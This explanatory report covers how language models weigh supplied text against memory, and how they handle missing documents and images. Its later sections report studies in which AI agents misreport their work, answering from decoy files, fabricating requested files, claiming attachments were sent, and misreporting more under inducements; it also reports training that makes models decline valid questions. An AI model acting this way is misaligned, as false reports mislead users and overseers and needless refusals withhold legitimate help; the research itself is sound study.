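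Some models still rarely resisted the false claim after such a reminder. GPT-5.5 followed the claim 98% of the time when the user's message stated the model's earlier answer, but 84% when that answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a book and attaches the book only afterwards creates roughly the second situation, so the model may be less likely to follow the book than if they had attached it first.

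### What else shifts the balance

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller tested 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The main set had 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets covered athletes, authors, companies and languages.

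Larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of remembered answers. This is partly because small models remember less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the book authors even when they were shown no false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give.

Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may hold even rare facts firmly enough that a country's fame no longer makes a difference. They also note that their word counts may not match the models' training data.

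How often a fact changes also seems to matter. Augenstein reports that supplied text persuades models less easily about facts that change than about facts that never do, even though users most need an up-to-date document for the facts that change. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none, but most of the questions were about facts that do not change, such as who directed a film.

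When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the text more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). This supports the idea that coherent text is more persuasive. But when they kept the one-line statement and inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells before the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In several other models, unrelated prose lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points. A longer passage can therefore change the result for reasons other than its argument.

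A model can rely on its memory instead when the supplied text is nonsensical. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in a passage with a name or other text, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training.

Real searches usually return more than one document, and the count on each side then matters. Xie and colleagues varied the mix of passages for and against what ChatGPT remembered:

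| Passages supporting memory | Passages against it | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% |

ChatGPT mostly gave the answer that most of the passages supported, but GPT-4 kept its remembered answer in half of the cases where two of three passages contradicted it. The order of the passages could matter as much as their number. With one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio (M) of 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), systems trained on many passages per question rarely fell back on memory, with ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

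Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question, while leaving the false statement unchanged, could change how often a model relied on memory by 80 percentage points according to their abstract and 95 according to their results. The larger figure is for Qwen3-14B, which responded very differently to a plain question than to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Further training after the main stage made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 points on average, but made the instruction-following version of Ministral rely on it more, by 21. A single percentage for how often models follow the supplied text therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

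These tests also use artificial conflicts about single facts. Augenstein's group compared such tests with documents returned by real searches. They found that real documents seldom contradict a model's memory, and that models reject them less often than the artificial tests suggest. They also found that models are less faithful to long texts. A whole novel's length therefore makes models less faithful to it, even though its coherence and its repetition of the same facts over hundreds of pages should make it persuasive.

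### Memory and context inside the model

Researchers have looked for the point inside a network where the supplied text and the model's memory combine. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. These are small units that each carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 XL, an early open model, has 1,200 attention heads.

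Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, told GPT-2 XL that the capital of France is Rome, asked for the capital, and switched off parts of the network to see how the answer changed. Early layers mainly built up information about each word. In the middle layers, the content of the question reached the last token, where the model produces its answer. In the later layers, some attention heads, which the researchers call memory heads, brought in "Paris" from training, while others, called context heads, copied "Rome" from the prompt. The researchers locate the conflict where the outputs of these two kinds of head combine.

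If this is right, removing one group of heads should let the other determine the answer. Across eight models, removing selected heads raised the share of answers based on memory from 50% to 94%, and removing others raised the share based on the text from 50% to 89%.

In one of their experiments, the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital. GPT-2 XL gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the true statement instead of recalling it from its weights. Its memory apparently determined which statement it copied, so an answer can come word for word from a document and still depend on the model's memory.

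The division of labour between heads turned out to be less fixed than their names suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) studied a small model, Gemma-2b, and picked four heads whose removal raised the probability of the text's answer by 11 to 18 percentage points when the false statement was a single sentence. When the false statement came in a coherent passage instead, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 13 and 17 points. A head's effect evidently depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

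Removing too many heads at once could also weaken the effect. In a test meant to make the model give its remembered answer despite a coherent false passage, the probability of that answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 after one head was removed and to 0.24 after three, but fell to 0.14 after ten. Each removal changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues select only attention heads that help in every type of conflict they test. They run the model once to record what those heads produce, then run it again and add a scaled copy of the recorded output. This made Gemma-2b and other small models return to their remembered answers in most cases, even when a coherent passage contradicted them. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a person using a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

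### Context-aware decoding

A simpler technique leaves the heads alone and works on the model's output. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding changes the scores in the following way:

1. Run the model on the question with the text attached, and record the score of each possible next token.
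2. Run it on the same question without the text, and record the scores again.
3. Combine the two scores for each token.
4. Choose a token using the combined scores, add it to the answer in both runs, and repeat.

The rule for combining them is

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without it

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0 the model behaves normally.

Suppose a user attaches *The Man in the High Castle* and asks what *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy* is. To keep the arithmetic short, let "film" and "novel" be the only possible answers, with these invented scores:

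| | Score for "film" | Score for "novel" | Probability of "novel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| With the text | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 82% |

The model remembers the television series so strongly that "film" stays ahead even with the book attached. But the book has narrowed the gap from 2.5 to 0.5. The adjustment takes this movement of 2.0 and adds it again, which puts "novel" 1.5 ahead. In general, the lead of one answer over another becomes

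adjusted lead = lead with the text + α × (lead with the text − lead without it)

With these scores, "novel" wins for any α above 0.25.

The same formula can also make a right answer less likely. Suppose the model already remembers that the *Grasshopper* is a novel, so that "novel" leads by 3.0 without the text, and a badly scanned copy of the book reduces the lead to 2.5. With α = 1, the adjusted lead is 2.0, and the probability of the right answer falls from 92% to 88%. This happens because the method favours whatever the text made more likely, which lowers the probability of an answer that the model was surer of before reading. The method also distorts the probabilities of words like "the" and "of", where the text and the model's memory don't conflict.

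Yu and colleagues' method, FIDES, therefore sets a new α for every token. It compares the two runs' probabilities and internal states, and measures how much the model's prediction changes between its middle and final layers. Large differences suggest a conflict and produce a larger α. In one test, α averaged 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on function words. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on two sets of questions with altered passages. AdaCAD, an earlier method, sets α from how far the two runs diverge, but less selectively than FIDES.

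| Method | Followed the text, Natural Questions | Exact match | Followed the text, PopQA | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 70.2% | 34.5% | 72.9% | 35.7% |
| Context-aware decoding, fixed α | 81.6% | 30.3% | 84.1% | 28.2% |
| AdaCAD | 84.2% | 38.1% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| FIDES | 88.2% | 43.4% | 90.6% | 44.1% |

In all twelve combinations of four models and three sets of questions, the models followed the text more with a fixed α, but their exact-match scores fell. FIDES improved both measures in every combination.

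The exact-match column is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues define the first measure as exact match on the samples that include the text, and the second as exact match on all samples. On a subset in which every sample included the text, the two should be identical, but the paper reports 87.7% and 42.9%. The two measures must use different scoring rules, so the second column is useful for ranking the methods but shouldn't be read as the share of questions a model got right.

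When the passages were unaltered and agreed with what the models remembered, the fixed α again did worse than ordinary decoding. For Llama 3 8B, the exact-match scores were 66.8% with the fixed α, 74.5% with ordinary decoding and 80.6% with FIDES. All these methods roughly double the time an answer takes, because the model has to run twice for each token. They also require the model's raw scores, which most commercial services do not provide. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for making models use their context and found no clear winner.

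### Training models to follow the text

A developer can instead train the model to give more weight to its context. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to their training data, with the altered answer marked as correct, so that a model could no longer succeed by memorising. The memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on news stories, a type of text not used in training. Accuracy on unaltered news stories rose by 4.4 points, which suggests that the training improved the model's reading comprehension as well as making it more likely to follow the passage. Accuracy on the original training questions fell by about 6 points, presumably because memory had been helping there. Xu and colleagues applied a similar principle in their paired training on research papers.

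Training can also teach a model to balance the supplied text against its memory. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small added component, 0.3% of the model's size. It gives the model three signals: whether the text is about the question, whether the facts agree, and whether the model could probably answer without help. With this component, misleading text overrode the model's correct knowledge 29 points less often than with a plain prompt, and good text filled gaps in its knowledge 21 points more often. Adding irrelevant material to the search results lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of 18.

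### What if the text is false?

A model that always follows its text will repeat any errors in it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "can faithfully follow wrong evidence". The altered passages in their experiments were false, so a model was marked correct for reporting that Ottawa is the capital of Australia.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (May 2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions about which people often hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each question came with a text stating the most common misconception. The model answered 15.0% of the questions correctly.

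This test was designed as a worst case, because a real search would seldom return a single document chosen to mislead. Chen and colleagues also did not ask Gemini the same questions without the text, so some of the failures may be questions it would have got wrong anyway. Others may be refusals or hedges, since the scoring allowed only right or wrong. Still, the result fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that a bare one-sentence claim, presented alone, could override what current models knew about even famous films.

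Chen and colleagues then tried a prompt that makes the model state the answer the text implies, state its own answer, compare the two, identify the claim on which they differ, and then decide. Accuracy on the misconceptions rose from 15% to 62%. On a larger set of passages into which the researchers had introduced errors, it rose from 63.0% to 78.1%.

But on the unaltered versions of those passages, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. Having learned to distrust the text, so to speak, the model distrusted good text as well. The figures allow a rough estimate of when the prompt is worth using. If a share f of the documents is false, it gains 15.1 points on those and loses 17.7 on the rest, so it comes out ahead only if

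15.1 × f > 17.7 × (1 − f)

which means that f must exceed 54%. Few people would use a search system in which most of the documents were false. A check on every document is therefore a poor default, though it might suit a source that someone has reason to suspect. A much simpler instruction, to use the text unless it contradicts established facts, scored 73.5% on the altered passages and so achieved most of the gain.

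The model's written account of how it resolved the conflict can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into this reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the text completely. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply to 28%, perhaps partly because the sentence worked as an instruction. Three Claude models gave nearly the same share of correct answers as before, so the written reasoning probably did not determine their answers.

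### Reporting a text and endorsing it

The choice between following a text and resisting it looks hard mainly because these experiments accept only one answer. A model asked about a web page on knuckles can accurately report the page's claim and add that the claim is wrong, without contradicting itself.

Which source should win depends on whether the user asks what a document says or whether it is right. A model asked who wins the Second World War in Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* should follow the novel and say the Axis powers, but it should rely on its memory of the real outcome when teaching history.

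In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always set the document aside when told to, while DeepSeek and Llama often failed to. Without an instruction, all five usually followed the document. That default is sensible when the user has attached a contract, but risky when the document is a page that a search returned.

Mason City removed *Friday Night Lights* and then put it back. If a librarian attaches the full text and asks whether it describes a sex act, the model should rely on the text over anything it remembers from complaints or from the television drama. Context-aware decoding or training for faithfulness would help, because an answer that follows the text is also the right one. If the librarian asks whether Bissinger's portrait of the team is accurate, the text can establish only what he wrote. Following the book more closely would help the model report his account,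 but not judge whether it is accurate.

In a third, more awkward case, a campaigner pastes in one explicit passage, says it comes from *Friday Night Lights*, and asks whether the book is suitable for a school. The passage is evidence about the book only if it really comes from the book, and nothing in the prompt establishes that. A model that simply followed its context would still describe the book as explicit. If the model remembers Bissinger's remark that he purposely kept sex out, it has a reason to doubt the attribution, though not enough to reject it. It should say that the pasted passage is explicit, that this doesn't fit what it recalls of the book, and that someone should look for the passage in a printed copy. The memorisation ratio would not count that reply, since it counts only answers that match the text or the model's memory.

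## Do models notice when the document is missing?

A model can't compare a text with its memory if it never received the text. An upload may fail, a tool may be unable to open the file, or an application may drop an attachment from the context after a few turns. The user still believes the model has the document, so they word their question accordingly. The useful reply is that the document is missing, but models often answer as if they had read it.

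### Broken tools and decoy files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. The models worked as agents with tools for reading files, listing a folder and searching the web, some of which the researchers had broken or removed. In the simplest test, the instructions said an attached file contained everything the model needed, but the reading tool didn't work. A model failed if it gave a definite answer without mentioning the problem or disclosing another source. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

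| Model | Reading tool broken, not reported | File irrelevant, not reported | Decoy file used, not reported | File not online, not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.0% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 67.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
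| Kimi K2 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Average of all 11 | 62.5% | 76.4% | 53.6% | 60.7% |

Ten of the 11 models did worse when the file opened normally but lacked the information they needed. No error message appeared in that case, so the models had to detect that the information was missing.

For the decoy test, the researchers named a file that the agent couldn't open, such as a set of slides. In the same folder they left a readable text file with a similar name, whose contents seemed to answer the question. GLM-4.5 answered from the decoy without telling the user in 90% of cases. In some runs the user had asked for a document marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL", and the agent presented another file's numbers as if they came from it. Someone who asks about a signed contract could get the terms of an early draft in the same way. Llama's rate was only 2.5%, but the measure counts only answers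 that match the decoy, so it excludes cases where a model guessed instead.

The last column comes from tasks that resemble giving a model a link it can't open. The model had to find, download and save an online document, and usually do something with its contents, but the document did not exist. On average, models saved a fake version of the file without any hint that it was synthetic in 45% of these tasks. GPT-5 often wrote fake files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest.

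### Answer formats and warnings

Many of the instructions required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models with high failure rates. In a separate test, they added an instruction not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal. The table shows how often the models still hid the problem. The two starting rates differ because the tests used different sets of tasks.

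| Model | Fixed format | Format removed | No warning | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

The reductions of 33 to 48 points are large, although the paper's abstract describes the effect of warnings as limited. But the warning is an inadequate safeguard, because the models still hid between a quarter and a half of the failures.

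*PhantomFill* (2026) isolates the effect of format more cleanly. A model gets the same document and question three times. It first answers in prose, then fills in a form where every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and finally fills in a form where every field requires a value. The documents deliberately omit the requested information, so any concrete answer is invented. Companies that use models to extract data from contracts often want forms of the third kind. If "liability cap" is a required field and the file is empty, the model has no way to report on the form that the information is missing.

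Warnings and looser formats address how the agent reports. Guo and colleagues also tried removing the follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download the file. Unreported failures fell by 2.5 to 20 points, but the models fabricated files about as often as before.

### Is it deception?

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. Their definition compares the agent's final report, R, with the full record of what it did, τ. A function Φ gives 1 if the goal g appears to have been met and 0 if not, and deception occurs when

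Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The report claims a success that the record doesn't support. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so an agent that overlooks an error message counts the same as one that hides it.

Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to make them believe something false, and some of the records come close to that. Agents logged lines such as "Dose found: None" and then stated a specific dose. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that it could not read or attach a Word file. Two steps later, it sent a welcome email saying that the employee handbook was attached. The relevant information was in the context, but the agent may have lost track of it or simply written what welcome emails usually say.

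Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that an error message is a weak signal because it is one line of text among many. Their explanation doesn't involve any aim to deceive. The format results support a fairly innocent explanation of some cases, since a model that must choose A, B, C or D has nowhere to write that the file didn't open.

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, such as claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool has reported that it doesn't exist. They ran each task in a neutral version and in one that added an inducement (pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or conflicting demands). In the tasks that required agents to use tools and report the results, all nine models misreported more often with the inducement, by 22 to 59 points.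 In eight of the nine models, incentives had the largest effect.

This is better evidence that the behaviour responds to goals, but the judge still classified what the agent said and did, which doesn't show why the agent acted that way. An agent told to preserve a department's original conclusion may misreport because it is following that instruction.

A model's later admission that it made something up doesn't settle whether it noticed at the time either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts a session in which Claude Fable 5 wrongly described what a script did, as confidently as it reported real measurements. When the user challenged it, the model wrote that these were "statements I invented to sound complete". The model generated this explanation of its motive afterwards, in reply to an accusation, so it may not describe what produced the first answer.

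"Deception" fits best when an agent writes a fake document, saves it under the requested name and then cites it. "Unreported failure" is more accurate for a multiple-choice answer given after a failed file read. That term also covers everything Guo and colleagues measured, without implying an intention that their experiment could not detect.

### Images that nobody supplied

Models that accept pictures behave similarly without any tools. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines the mirage effect as describing a picture that was never provided, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that the scene is hypothetical. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real picture.

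The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates, but no images. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

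Instructing models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Adding the line "number of image attachments: 1", which imitates what an application might insert when a user attaches a picture, also raised the rate. Models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through programming interfaces, but this line largely removed that advantage. This matters in practice because an application could easily insert such a line even when the image failed to load.

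Models can also answer correctly without the image. On six standard tests, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers removed the images. GPT-5.1 did worse on three of the tests when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention the removal. A closed-book control may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer without the input if the prompt says it is missing.

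### From images to documents

Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that combine images and text, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to contracts or novels. But part of the explanation probably applies to those documents too, because models tend to accept a question's presuppositions. "What does clause 14 say?" presupposes a contract, just as "What fracture is visible in this X-ray?" presupposes an X-ray.

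*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this tendency in text with 62,411 invented terms and names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Six fairly small open models treated the invention as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant, a question that assumes there is something to explain. Gemma 3 made things up 73.3% of the time overall and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%, though models that declined more often to discuss invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones.

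The main difference between images and texts is that a model may remember the text. A private X-ray is unlikely to be in the training data, so a detailed description of a missing one is invented. If a user forgets to attach *Pride and Prejudice*, however, a model can still give a largely accurate account of it. In that case, the model is at fault if it lets the user think the account came from the attachment.

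Part of the mechanism may also be specific to images. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues hypothesise that mirages have two sources. Sometimes the model answers from the wording of the question, and sometimes it forms a false visual representation and answers from that. As evidence, they report that mirage-like answers were easier to recognise from a model's internal states on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues to the answer, than on questions with more helpful wording. The first source could apply to any missing document, but the second has no obvious counterpart in a text-only model.

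### When part of the text is missing

Models often receive incomplete documents because a search system may pass on only a few passages. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two models reference material that covered some parts of a question but not others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. A one-sentence instruction to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%, though Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

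The instruction worked much better here than Guo and colleagues' warning did, perhaps because these models only had to answer from a text in front of them, without keeping track of failed tools. An "unsupported" answer can still be true. Without an instruction, the user may want the model to fill gaps from memory, as long as the answer shows which parts come from memory.

A missing definition is harder to notice because the passage looks complete without it. A contract might define "Business Day" on page two to exclude Fridays, then use the term on page thirty without explanation. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra on questions that depend on such definitions, first without the definition and then with it. The models repeated some of their wrong answers when asked again, so a user who checks an answer by repeating the question may be falsely reassured.

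### Why training favours an answer

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to two features of training. The first is that ignoring the image often costs the model very little. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H measure the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The extra training loss of the best model that ignores images, compared with the best model that uses them, is

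H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the answers in the training data are evenly split, ignoring the image adds 1 bit of loss per question. If 90% of the answers are "no", it adds only about 0.47 bits. The easier it is to predict the answers from the questions, the less training pushes the model to use the image. In the researchers' own collection, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image.

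The second feature is that training examples rarely have a missing or mismatched image, so the training loss rarely penalises a model for answering without an image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People mostly collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease when the image was absent.

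They tested the second idea by further training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. When an image was blank or wrong, the correct response was to decline. The table shows how often the model answered as if a bad image were the right one, and how often it wrongly declined when the image was good.

| Further training on | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Wrongly declined |
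|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row is the best evidence for the explanation, because ordinary training on good examples made the model far more likely to answer from bad ones. The fourth row shows that general training in declining didn't solve the problem, so the model had to be trained on the particular kinds of bad input.

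The small model that Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained on research papers changed similarly. After standard training, it declined to answer less often when the evidence was missing.

### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' full method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the model to match each question with its correct image instead of other images. The second shows the model each question four times, with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field, and teaches it to decline to answer in the last three cases. The first stage alone made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirages more common, so most of the method's benefit evidently comes from the second.

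The researchers trained ten open models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random starting points. The models answered from a blank or wrong image 45% to 88% of the time before training and 3% to 18% of the time afterwards. The automatic judge tended to count too many mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after. The rate also fell on an outside test, MMStar, from 38.0% to 5.2%.

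The drawback is that models also decline when the image is fine. Over four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined an average of 14.8% of valid questions, up from 2.6%, and individual runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run, InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A simple instruction to abstain also sharply reduced mirages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but made it decline 38% of valid questions.

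After training, every model had the most trouble with wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Models showed the same weakness with the decoy files. A developer could apply the method to documents by pairing each question in turn with the right contract, no contract, an unrelated text and a similar contract between other parties. The similar contract would probably still be the hardest to catch, and supplying one is also the mistake a busy user is most likely to make.

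### Current models

Developers now test for missing inputs before release. Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for a model's false claims about what it has been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set require tools the model doesn't have, and those in the second refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the first set and 93.8% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 89.5% and 91.8%.

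Those models date from early 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

*DECEPEVAL* tests models from several developers. In the neutral version of its tool-use tasks, misreporting ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 9.3%. With inducements, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 36.8%. The neutral rates are much lower than those Guo and colleagues found in 2025, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

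A 6% error rate on missing attachments is tolerable for most users. If one upload in a hundred failed and the model invented an answer in 6.2% of those cases, about one conversation in 1,600 would contain an invented answer. But the affected users would get no warning, and a prompt that announces an attachment or demands a value in every field could raise the error rate well above 6%.

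## When should a model insist on seeing the source?

When a model notices that a document is missing, whether it should insist on seeing the text depends on how much the text would improve the answer, how much harm a mistake could do and how hard the text is to get. The model can answer from memory if the user only wants to know how *Pride and Prejudice* ends, but guessing at a clause could lead a business to accept a bad settlement.

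### Between a verdict and a refusal

Suppose a school librarian asks whether Terry Pratchett's *Soul Music* is suitable for 12-year-olds and attaches nothing. The model has at least six reasonable choices:

| Choice | What the librarian gets |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory, and say so | A verdict, with a warning that the model doesn't have the book |
| Describe the reputation only | What reviewers recommend and who has objected, with no verdict of the model's own |
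| Give a conditional verdict | "It should be fine if your policy excludes only explicit sex and the book has none" |
| Fetch the text | A verdict after the model has opened a copy the school can access |
| Ask for the text | A request for the e-book, or for the chapters that worry the librarian |
| Abstain | An explanation that the evidence is too thin for a verdict |

The model can combine these. It might say what it remembers and ask for the e-book in the same reply.

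A model can't reliably tell whether it is drawing on a novel or on reviews of it, but it can still say that an answer comes from memory. That only depends on whether the novel is in its context, which the application can check. The phrase "from memory" can mislead, though, because when a person says it about a book, we assume that they once read the book, whereas a model may have trained only on descriptions. It is more accurate for the model to say, "I don't have the book here, and what I know of it may come from reviews."

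A conditional verdict works well for contracts. In the invented case of the dental clinics, the model could have told the manager that hosting agreements often limit liability to a year's fees, that the settlement offer is reasonable if this contract does the same without exceptions, and that she should look for exceptions in the schedules before accepting. This answer would have required no more information than the bad advice it gave.

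### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong without the text and q the chance that it is wrong with it. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of obtaining the text, including the user's time. Answering immediately costs p × L on average, while getting the text first costs q × L + c. The model should therefore ask for the text if

(p − q) × L > c

Suppose having the text would reduce the model's chance of error from 0.20 to 0.05, and finding and uploading it would cost the user the equivalent of $10. If the question is about a contract and a wrong answer would cost $500, having the text saves 0.15 × $500 = $75 on average, so the model should ask for it. If the user is chatting about a classic and a mistake would cause embarrassment equivalent to losing $5, having the text saves 75 cents on average, so the model should answer without it. With these figures,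 asking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $67.

The result also depends on who obtains the text. If the model can fetch it with a search that costs 10 cents, it should run the search even for the casual chat, since 75 cents is more than 10. But the search only helps if it returns the text itself. For a novel under copyright, it may return only reviews and plot summaries, which leave q close to p.

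The cost of obtaining a text can also be spread over several questions. If the user has twenty casual questions about the same classic, the total saving is $15, which justifies a $10 upload that no single question would justify on its own.

Labelling an answer as remembered reduces the harm from an error, because a user who knows the model hasn't seen the document is less likely to act on a mistake. Suppose an error would cost $100, an unlabelled answer from memory costs $20 on average, and getting the text first costs $15. The model should then ask for the text. But if the label halves the damage from a mistake, the remembered answer costs $10 on average, and the model should give it. This assumes that users read the label and that it doesn't discourage them from using correct answers.

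When nobody can obtain the text, the model should abstain if p × L is greater than the cost of leaving the question unanswered. In the contract example, p × L is $100, so the model should abstain if going without an answer would cost the user less than $100.

### When the model misjudges its memory

The rule requires the model to estimate p, which it can easily get wrong. With the contract figures, it should ask for the text whenever p is above 0.07. Suppose the true value is 0.20 but the model estimates 0.06. It calculates that the text would save only $5, less than the $10 it costs to obtain, so the model answers without the text. On average, this mistake loses $65, because the text would have saved $75 for that $10.

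The opposite mistake costs much less. If the true value is 0.06 and the model estimates 0.20, it spends $10 to save $5. As long as the text doesn't make the answer worse, an unnecessary request can't waste more than c, while an overconfident answer can cost nearly all of L. A model that is unsure of its memory should therefore lean towards asking for the text when the stakes are high. In the casual chat, its estimate hardly matters, because even if it were certain to be wrong without the text, the text would save only 0.95 × 5 = $4.75, which is less than $10.

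A model that is probably right about a contract may still need to see the text. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it remembers a standard form well, with p = 0.03, and a 20% chance that it has confused the form with another, with p = 0.60. The average p is 0.144, so seeing the text would save $47 and the model should ask for it.

A model may also become overconfident after answering earlier questions about a document well. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall gets worse as a question departs from the way the fact appeared in training. A model that correctly names a novel's narrator may therefore still fail when asked about one of its chapters in an unusual way.

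The text can also make an answer worse, as it did in the experiments where models summarized a few classics better from memory than with the book. In such cases p is smaller than q, so the left side of the inequality is negative. The model should then answer from memory, if it can recognize such a case.

### Which documents call for the text

Having the source text helps a model most when the answer depends on exact wording, because models tend to remember a document's gist better than its wording. This applies to contracts and statutes, and also to novels judged under a law like Iowa's ban on school library books that describe sex acts.

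An obscure document leaves little in a model's weights, and one published after its training leaves nothing. A revised document, such as an amended statute, may be more dangerous than either, because the model can remember the old version in detail without any sign that it is out of date.

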